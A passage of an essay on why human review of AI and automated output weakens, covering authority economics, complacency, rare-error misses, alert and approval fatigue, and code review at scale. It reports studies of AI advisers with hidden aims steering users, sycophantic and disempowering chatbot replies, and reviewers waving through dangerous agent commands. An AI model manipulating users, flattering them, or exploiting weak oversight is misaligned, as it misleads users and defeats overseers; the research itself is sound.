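Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026) gives a small example of people checking an answer within a frame they didn't set. Staff at a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant checked that the sources behind an answer existed, but not whether anyone had updated them in 2026, and nobody had.

In an essay of November 2026, the management scholar Nicolai Foss uses a distinction from economics to interpret human approval of AI output. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who has formal authority to choose a supplier but knows nothing about suppliers will usually approve whatever the purchasing clerk proposes, so the clerk has real authority over the choice.

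In a simple version of their model, a manager gains B from choosing the right project. The clerk knows the options with probability e, and the clerk's favourite is also right for the manager with probability α. If neither of them knows the options, nothing goes ahead. A manager who investigates successfully gets B, and one who relies on the clerk gets αeB on average, so the benefit of investigating is

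B × (1 − αe)

If B is $1,000, e is 0.5 and α is 0.8, finding out is worth up to $600 of the manager's time. With a better clerk, for whom e and α are both 0.95, it is worth only about $98. A more capable and better-aligned subordinate therefore acquires more real authority, although the manager's formal powers stay the same.

The model explains why a sensible person might sign off an AI assistant's analysis without examining its framing. In the model, that person has to know α, the chance that the assistant's preferences suit them. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could not know α. They might have noticed a false figure, but they had no reason to ask why the agent preferred yield per hectare.

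Foss also points out that approvals that draw on one model are not independent. Suppose an analyst, a manager and a lawyer each have a 20% chance of missing a problem in a report. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Now suppose all three read a summary from the same assistant, which leaves the problem out 10% of the time, and that nobody who relies on the summary can then find it. Each person can still have a 20% chance of missing the problem overall, but the chance that all three miss it rises to about 10%, and adding a fourth approver who reads the same summary would hardly reduce it.

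Ten consultancies that give the same data to the same model may all reach the same conclusion because its output is biased the same way each time. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that this could create a false consensus, and could make AI safety reviews less independent if the reviewers also rely on the AI.

### Agreeable tone and confident answers

People may not notice that an assistant is steering them if it is pleasant and useful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a friend. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, and they shifted people's preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the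 financial decisions, 87% of participants still called the adviser helpful when it had only the hidden aim, and 79% did when it also used established influence tactics.

Even an assistant with no hidden aim can encourage people to accept its answers. A web search may return three pages that disagree, which gives the reader a reason to think, while an assistant usually returns one fluent answer. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that such an answer lowers people's threshold for feeling that they know enough, though they did not test this explanation against others, such as simple trust in AI.

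Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has a similar effect. If an officer types "this claimant seems to be exaggerating, doesn't she?", the assistant may give three reasons to think so. It may give another officer, who describes the same claimant as honest, three reasons to pay. Each officer then believes that a second opinion has confirmed their own, when the assistant has strengthened the frame they supplied.

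Commercial incentives can make assistants more agreeable, even where a developer's written rules discourage flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training had probably weakened other safeguards against sycophancy.

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, using automated methods that protected users' privacy. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. In some, Claude emphatically endorsed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it gave definitive verdicts on the character of people it knew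 only from the user's description, or wrote complete personal messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters than in technical work. The figures measure the potential for harm visible in a conversation, since the researchers could rarely see what happened afterwards. They are also weak evidence about offices, where a colleague may read a letter before it goes out. But users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a company that trains its assistant to earn good ratings could unintentionally encourage disempowering behaviour.

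## Monitoring a system that is usually right

In many jobs, software pays the claims, holds the aircraft at its altitude or keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature, and a person watches in case it fails. An officer who consults an assistant has already noticed a question, but nothing prompts the person watching to ask one. If the software seldom fails, that person tends to watch less.

The inequality from the first section explains part of this, since a check is worth less when errors are rarer. People also direct their attention without calculating what a check is worth. For example, someone with three tasks on one screen looks most at the one that keeps needing correction. Reliability can also make each check less effective, because an officer who meets two errors a year gets little practice at recognising them, and someone who isn't doing the work loses track of its current state.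 A more reliable system therefore lowers p, the chance of an error, and may later lower d, the chance that a check would reveal it. At an error rate of 0.2%, the officer's check saved $5 on average. If the officer then goes from spotting half of the errors to spotting a quarter, the check saves $2.50.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of this problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection not chosen to suit a person.

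One of those tasks is taking over in an emergency. An operator's manual skill fades without use, yet a takeover usually happens when the process is behaving strangely and needs more skill than normal. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used this time to develop predictions and plans, which current readings alone do not supply. An operator who has to act within a minute of an alarm has no time to develop them.

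Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happened on the display. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct.

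In another irony, which Bainbridge considers more serious, a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it may not be good enough to judge the results either. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The company also cannot save money by hiring an unskilled monitor because, as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out, such a person would not know what to look for.

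Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong when work is easier to check than to do, as when a reviewer can compare a recommendation with the wording of a policy. Her argument applies best where checking means redoing the work, as it would for a fraud score that combines hundreds of variables.

Monitors do not always become passive. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. In a study she cites, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

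Mitchell and colleagues apply the ironies to people who supervise AI agents. They cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. The developers lost track of the state of their own software, much as a plant operator loses track of the state of a boiler, and had trouble finding even simple faults.

### Steady and changing reliability

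In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published what they described as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation affects performance. An earlier report on the work, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes 24 adults using a simple flight simulator. They steered with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at the right level while automation monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of its normal range. The automation corrected most of these faults, and the participant had about ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

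For some participants, the automation corrected the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or nine out of 16. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine. Participants with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the automation missed. Those with constant reliability caught a much smaller share, and the gap grew over the two hours of the experiment. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

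Participants whose automation missed seven faults in every block did no better at catching them than those whose automation missed two, which surprised the researchers. The experiment therefore does not show that people neglect a system because it is reliable, though it is often read that way. Practice does not explain why participants with changing reliability did better, since they had an average of 4.5 faults per block to catch, fewer than the seven in the less reliable constant condition. The researchers' explanation is that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and revise it only if the device starts to behave differently. An insurer's software that misjudges slow leaks at the same rate every week may thus get less scrutiny than software whose error rate varies from week to week.

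Parasuraman and colleagues found that when monitoring the gauges was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed. When they had three tasks, they looked away from the gauges, partly because the researchers had instructed them to concentrate on steering and fuel. Some of what the researchers called complacency was therefore participants following instructions. Employers who give staff a queue to clear as well as a system to monitor similarly suggest that the queue should get most of their attention.

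Experience does not seem to prevent complacency. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Why people miss rare errors

People searching images also miss a target more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Professionals often search for even rarer targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the share of cases with a target well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

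Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested expert readers on the same cancers under two conditions. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, expert readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set of images where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, the higher miss rate in the clinic can't be explained by those cancers being harder to see.

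Two changes in behaviour probably contribute. People who search for rare targets demand stronger evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they find nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). Demanding stronger evidence is partly sensible, because the same sign is less likely to indicate a target when targets are rare. Suppose a shadow is eight times as likely to appear on a scan with a tumour as on one without. If half of all scans contain a tumour, a scan with the shadow has about an 89% chance of containing one. If only one scan in a hundred contains a tumour, the chance is about 7%.

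Some of the laboratory effect may come from haste. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses are easily reduced by letting people correct their responses. A claims officer can usually make such a correction by reopening a file. But hasty key presses are less likely to explain the cancers missed on mammograms, which experts read as part of their clinical work.

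*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tested to help people find rare targets. Slowing people down did not help, and neither did having two people search together. The only change that helped was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and telling people whether they had found the targets, but this also led to more false alarms.

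A system's overall error rate can hide rare types of error. About 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it appears in fewer than 0.05%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security to study items this uncommon, and found that players were very bad at detecting them. An officer may likewise be good at spotting altered dates, which turn up every month, but miss the one invoice in several years from a plumber who does not exist.

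### What false alarms teach a reviewer

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 5% of the good ones. The reviewer therefore flags seven wrong outputs and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so only 7 of 57 flags, about 12%, are justified. In general, if p is the error rate, h the share of errors caught and f the share of good outputs flagged, the justified share is

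p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

The share depends heavily on p, which the reviewer does not control. Here is the same reviewer, with the same skill, working with three different systems:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Wrong outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share of flags justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 | 7 | 50 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 50 | 1.4% |

With the middle system, colleagues who look into the flags find nothing wrong seven times out of eight, and presumably tell the reviewer. Nobody tells the reviewer about the three errors he or she missed, at least until a customer complains. The reviewer therefore gets about 50 reasons to be less suspicious and perhaps none to be more suspicious.

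The natural response is to flag only the most obvious cases. Suppose the reviewer now flags 1% of good outputs but catches only 40% of the errors. That makes about 14 flags, of which 29% are justified. A supervisor who counts needless flags will see a large improvement, although missed errors have doubled from three to six. To make half the flags justified while still catching seven errors, the reviewer would have to flag no more than seven of the 990 good outputs, which takes far better judgement, not just more caution about flagging.

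As with the sceptical officer who stopped some valid claims, the insurer may still want the original reviewer's 57 flags, because a missed error can cost far more than a needless check. But being wrong seven times out of eight discourages the reviewer.

### How much the system does

A system's design, as well as its error rate, affects how well people cope when it fails. The four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens listed, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, are the stages of automation. The level of automation is how much of a stage the system takes over. Slides hosted by NASA illustrate stages and levels with a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. At an early stage, it helps assess the situation by showing all nearby aircraft (a low level) or only the most threatening one (a high level). At a later stage, it helps with the decision by offering options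 such as climbing or turning left, or by telling the pilot to climb. The degree of automation combines stage and level, and is higher for later stages and higher levels.

More automation could help in normal conditions and do more damage when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by the psychologist Linda Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

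More automation generally went with better performance in normal operation (an average of +0.51) but worse performance after the automation broke down (an average of −0.34, from nine experiments). People also tended to know less about the current state of the task when the automation did more (−0.29), though the experiments disagreed and two found the opposite.

The harm seemed greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. For that shift, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. Having to choose may keep people thinking about the situation, which would make highlighting an invoice date safer than displaying "Recommended: decline". But only two of the experiments covering the shift measured performance after a breakdown, so −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule. The rankings also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant,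 so they cannot show how much worse people performed.

Nearly all the participants were students or other novices. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. With more automation, the crews were more aware of the situation and performed no worse during failures. Elsewhere, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should study complex work directly instead of extrapolating from laboratory tasks.

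Wickens and colleagues reply that the study tested a failure in the plant rather than in the automation. A valve did not close, but the automation kept guiding crews through the procedure, and a good aid should help with a broken valve. They also object that crews in the awareness test had to say which readings mattered, not what the readings were, and that the study had only eight crews in each condition. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch with more automation.

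The objection about the valve is strong, because the lumberjack effect concerns people whose aid has failed. But evidence from experienced staff is still missing, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether the effect extends to real workplaces.

### An AI that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of them students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell with each block of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero.

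Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened and gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Researchers call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it makes people think before they see the system's answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Physicians using the AI never produced the best available result. In the first block, the AI alone would have done better. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than a second group of physicians did before seeing its recommendations.

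Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

Perhaps so few participants noticed the AI getting worse because a doctor can see when the AI disagrees with them, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two will disagree on 30% of recordings, mostly because the doctor is wrong. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they will disagree on 45%. That is one or two more disagreements in a block of ten, which the doctor could easily attribute to difficult recordings or a bad day. Participants seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own answers began to fall before trust in the AI did, although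 their unaided accuracy had not significantly changed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own judgement instead of the AI.

Answering first did not help. The two groups had similar accuracy overall, but in the last block those who answered first did worse, at 52% compared with 65%. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, their final answers matched the AI's on the other 48% of recordings, even though they had already committed to an answer.

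The last block is hard to interpret, though. The researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong, so they cannot tell how much the mismatch itself affected the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may also have had an effect. It is also unusual for a system to go from 90% to useless within 40 cases. A slower decline would give doctors more time to notice, but the change on any one day would be smaller.

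Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the person who corrects single outputs from those who watch a system's results over weeks. One of Schlicker's suggestions is software that tracks shifts in how common a diagnosis is, but this would have missed the failure in this trial. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The AI labelled six of ten as abnormal in the first block, then seven, then six, and five in the last block, where every answer was wrong. A hospital could have detected that failure only by comparing some of the AI's answers with diagnoses it had confirmed another way, such as by an ultrasound scan of the heart.

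## Workload, time limits and repeated approval requests

A reviewer who works for eight hours and gives each case five minutes can review 96 cases. If the software sends 600 cases a day, the same reviewer has 48 seconds for each. The average time available is

(number of reviewers × hours each works) ÷ number of cases

and none of these terms depends on how conscientious the reviewer is. Giving all 600 cases five minutes would take 50 hours a day, which is more than six people's work. A manager who assigns one person to the queue has therefore limited the depth of review before anyone opens a file, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about quality. A more careful successor would have to speed up too, or fall behind by 504 cases a day. A target of 600 closed cases has the same effect.

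The reviewer can still choose how to spend the eight hours. In the worked example from Lijo's model of checking, an error takes five minutes to find on average, so a check lasting t minutes finds an existing error with probability

1 − e^(−t/5)

Suppose a reviewer has a 63% chance of catching an error in a five-minute check and a 15% chance in a 48-second check. If 2% of the 600 cases are wrong, there are 12 errors. Checking every case for 48 seconds catches about 1.8 of them on average, while spending the same eight hours on five-minute checks of 96 random cases catches only 1.2, because the chance of finding an error rises fastest in the first seconds of a check.

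The comparison changes if it takes 40 seconds just to open a file and see what it is about. Skimming then leaves eight seconds of checking per case and catches 0.3 errors, while examining 96 cases still catches 1.1. Either way, at least ten of the 12 errors get through. The reviewer could catch more errors by picking the most suspicious cases. If the chosen 96 contained half of the errors, the reviewer would catch about 3.5. But a reviewer who picked them by the software's own score would be relying on the software to find its own errors.

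### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna could reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

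At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 70 doctors working full-time for two months. The average may not describe how anyone handled a single claim, since a doctor who signs off 50 denials in ten seconds is approving them as a batch.

Cigna disputes the criticism, saying that the system, called PxDx, checks after treatment whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, so nobody is refused care. But 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to exercise medical judgement, and if matching codes needs none, the doctor's review adds nothing to the software's decision. Cigna's reply is therefore a better defence of the software than of the doctors' role. ProPublica's figures also don't show how many denials were wrong, because a quick rejection can still be correct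 under the policy.

Patients sued Cigna in California. According to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025), a federal judge let part of the case proceed in March 2025. The judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but allowed them to amend those claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to a court filing, *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were to testify only once for both this case and a similar one in Connecticut.

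### A ten-second countdown

Time pressure might also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit lowered accuracy without making people consult the assistant more often, but their participants were solving puzzles. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates for the same images. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

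One common DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. Experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 judgements (about 7%) each. In these cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and with only 19 widely varying cases in each group, it could be due to chance.

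The evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI is firmer. If I is the first estimate, A the AI's and F the final one, the researchers measured reliance as

|F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|)

The score measures how far an expert moves toward the AI's estimate, from zero for ignoring it to one for adopting it. An expert who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Experts would have changed some of their estimates even without advice, because people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and hurried estimates may vary more.

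The experts may have been sensible to rely more on the AI when they were short of time. When they worked alone, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 points to 15.3. With the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. The AI thus reduced the average error by about 1.8 points without the countdown and 3.1 with it, though the difference between these reductions could easily be due to chance. At the 25% line, however, the AI's advice led experts to replace a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, and a wrong answer with a right one only 29 times.

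A countdown on each image also differs from a long queue, which lets a reviewer give some cases more time than others. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases. A reviewer with 600 files can spend five minutes on a strange one and make up the time on others, if they are still reading closely enough to notice that it is strange.

### Alert fatigue

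Hospital software interrupts doctors with warnings and reminders, and doctors dismiss most of them. People commonly blame alert fatigue, a term that covers two explanations. One is overload, in which a doctor who receives many alerts lacks the time or attention to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as the doctor gets used to it, even if there are few others. A hospital could reduce overload by sending fewer alerts, but desensitisation would call for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

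In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared the two explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013, the software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due for a vaccine) and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

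Each additional reminder that clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. If the effect compounds, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague would accept them about a third as often (0.7³ = 0.34). About a quarter of the reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Separately from the number of reminders, each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% lower acceptance rate.

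Ancker and colleagues found only weak evidence for desensitisation. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was for flu vaccinations in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, however, and the researchers cite another study in which doctors' response to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

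The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference, but the study had no data on time pressure, so it can't rule out that being busy is harmful. A part-time doctor who sees 30 patients a day can have the same yearly total as a full-time one who sees 15. Clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders, which does not fit the overload explanation well.

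A doctor who knows that a patient refused a vaccine in March can reasonably dismiss the same reminder in June without reconsidering it. Clinicians dismissed 88% of later reminders for the same patient when they had dismissed the first one, and 52% when they had accepted it. Doctors who remember the patient's refusal could produce this pattern, but so could doctors who have stopped reading the reminders. Their responses would differ only when something has changed, such as the patient now being willing to have the vaccine.

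The timing of alerts may matter as well as their number. In the health centres Ancker studied, reminders usually appeared when a clinician opened the patient's record. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at this point, because they had opened the record to do something else.

### Approval prompts in coding agents

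An AI coding agent such as Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. A developer may get dozens of these requests a day, usually in the middle of other work. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same person is both working with the agent and supervising it. Approval fatigue is a decline in attention in someone who is repeatedly asked to approve the same kind of thing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which introduced a system for approving actions automatically, reported that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

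A high approval rate is weak evidence that people aren't reading the requests, since most commands are harmless. To test whether people were reading them, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. An automatic system blocked 89% of the same commands.

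The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were in a test environment with no files of their own to lose, so L in the inequality for when checking is worthwhile was close to zero. The decline over a session could also have occurred because people who clicked quickly got more requests and so made up more of those who reached the fiftieth. Anthropic published the results to support making its automatic system the default. Gomes and McPeak, of the coding-tool company Cursor, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, but they too were announcing an automatic replacement for the prompts.

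In Anthropic's figures for ordinary use, users rejected 3% of requests to carry out an action but 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some plans are probably just worse than the average command. But a developer typically sees a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they wanted, while a request to run a command interrupts work already under way. The same people who approve commands with little thought evidently do evaluate the agent's proposals when there are fewer and each matters more.

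Many users avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A user can think carefully once, when writing a rule, instead of at every request, but most of these rules were very broad. Permission to run any Python program, for example, also covers a program that deletes a database.

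Experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces an Anthropic study, reports that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when needed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. Users can interrupt an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong problem, but they can't react fast enough to stop it from deleting a file in a fraction of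 a second.

### Shortcuts for reviewing code

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants rarely watched an agent while it was running. They put more effort into planning the work with the agent beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards.

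Review was slow partly because the developers had not written the code. They also had to reread everything after each correction, because an agent asked to fix one problem may change something elsewhere. Developers used four shortcuts to save time. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the code followed it. They treated passing tests as proof the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know.

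Each shortcut replaces a long check with a shorter one that can miss particular errors. Tests, for example, cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and the agent may have written the tests itself. If it misunderstood what happens when a customer cancels an order twice, the code and the test can contain the same mistake, and the test will pass. Trusting the agent in areas the developer does not know is even riskier. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and thought the code looked right, but said he was "not a judge of Go".

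Some participants also felt more confident when two different agents gave similar answers. Such agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

The developers used shortcuts only for some work. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes needed only for a demonstration. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, since nobody can follow everything an agent does. The interviews covered only 17 volunteers, so they cannot show how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through.

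### Twice the output and no more reversals

If review becomes shallower as output grows, more bad work should get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this among 802 developers at one software company and found none. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 at the start of 2025.

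The company's total output grew even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing it grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle. The company relied increasingly on software for review:

| Share of code changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
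| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have approved most of the extra changes without comment. Approval without comment is an imperfect sign of shallow review, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and find nothing to add.

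Human review did not decline specifically for AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes made by the same developer in the same month. Changes labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes in open-source AI projects, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a relatively small number of prolific contributors may account for much of it.

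Despite this, the share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against the prediction that less human review quickly leads to worse code. The automated reviewers may have caught the errors that people used to catch, or the silent approvals may have replaced reviews that rarely found anything serious.

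Reversals are a narrow measure of quality, however. Somebody has to notice a problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo the change rather than repair it. Counting reversals therefore misses undiscovered security holes and code that works but is hard to modify. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The number of reversals can also grow even when their percentage does not. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all changes rose to about 1.8 times.

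Code review also spreads knowledge of how a system works, and a reversal rate does not measure whether fewer people now understand the code. Problems that develop slowly had little time to appear. The share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, and the study ended in April 2026, so much of the code it covers was less than six months old.

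## Accountability and the cost of disagreeing with the system

Even a reviewer with plenty of time to read a file closely may approve a recommendation they think is wrong, because objecting is risky. Suppose the software recommends paying a claim for a burst pipe, but the claims officer suspects a slow leak, which the policy excludes. If the officer pays and the leak turns out to have been slow, the file shows that they followed the recommendation. But if they refuse and the pipe did burst, a manager will ask why they ignored the software.

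In an office where staff have to justify overrides, the consequences usually look like this:

| | Recommendation to pay was right | Recommendation to pay was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer follows it** | The claimant gets the money and nobody asks the officer anything | The insurer bears the loss and the officer can point to the software |
| **Officer overrides it** | The claimant goes without the money and the officer gets the blame | The insurer avoids a loss, but the officer has had to justify the decision and may get no credit |

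The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?* describes the same protection for public officials who agree with a validated tool, because they can say they followed it.

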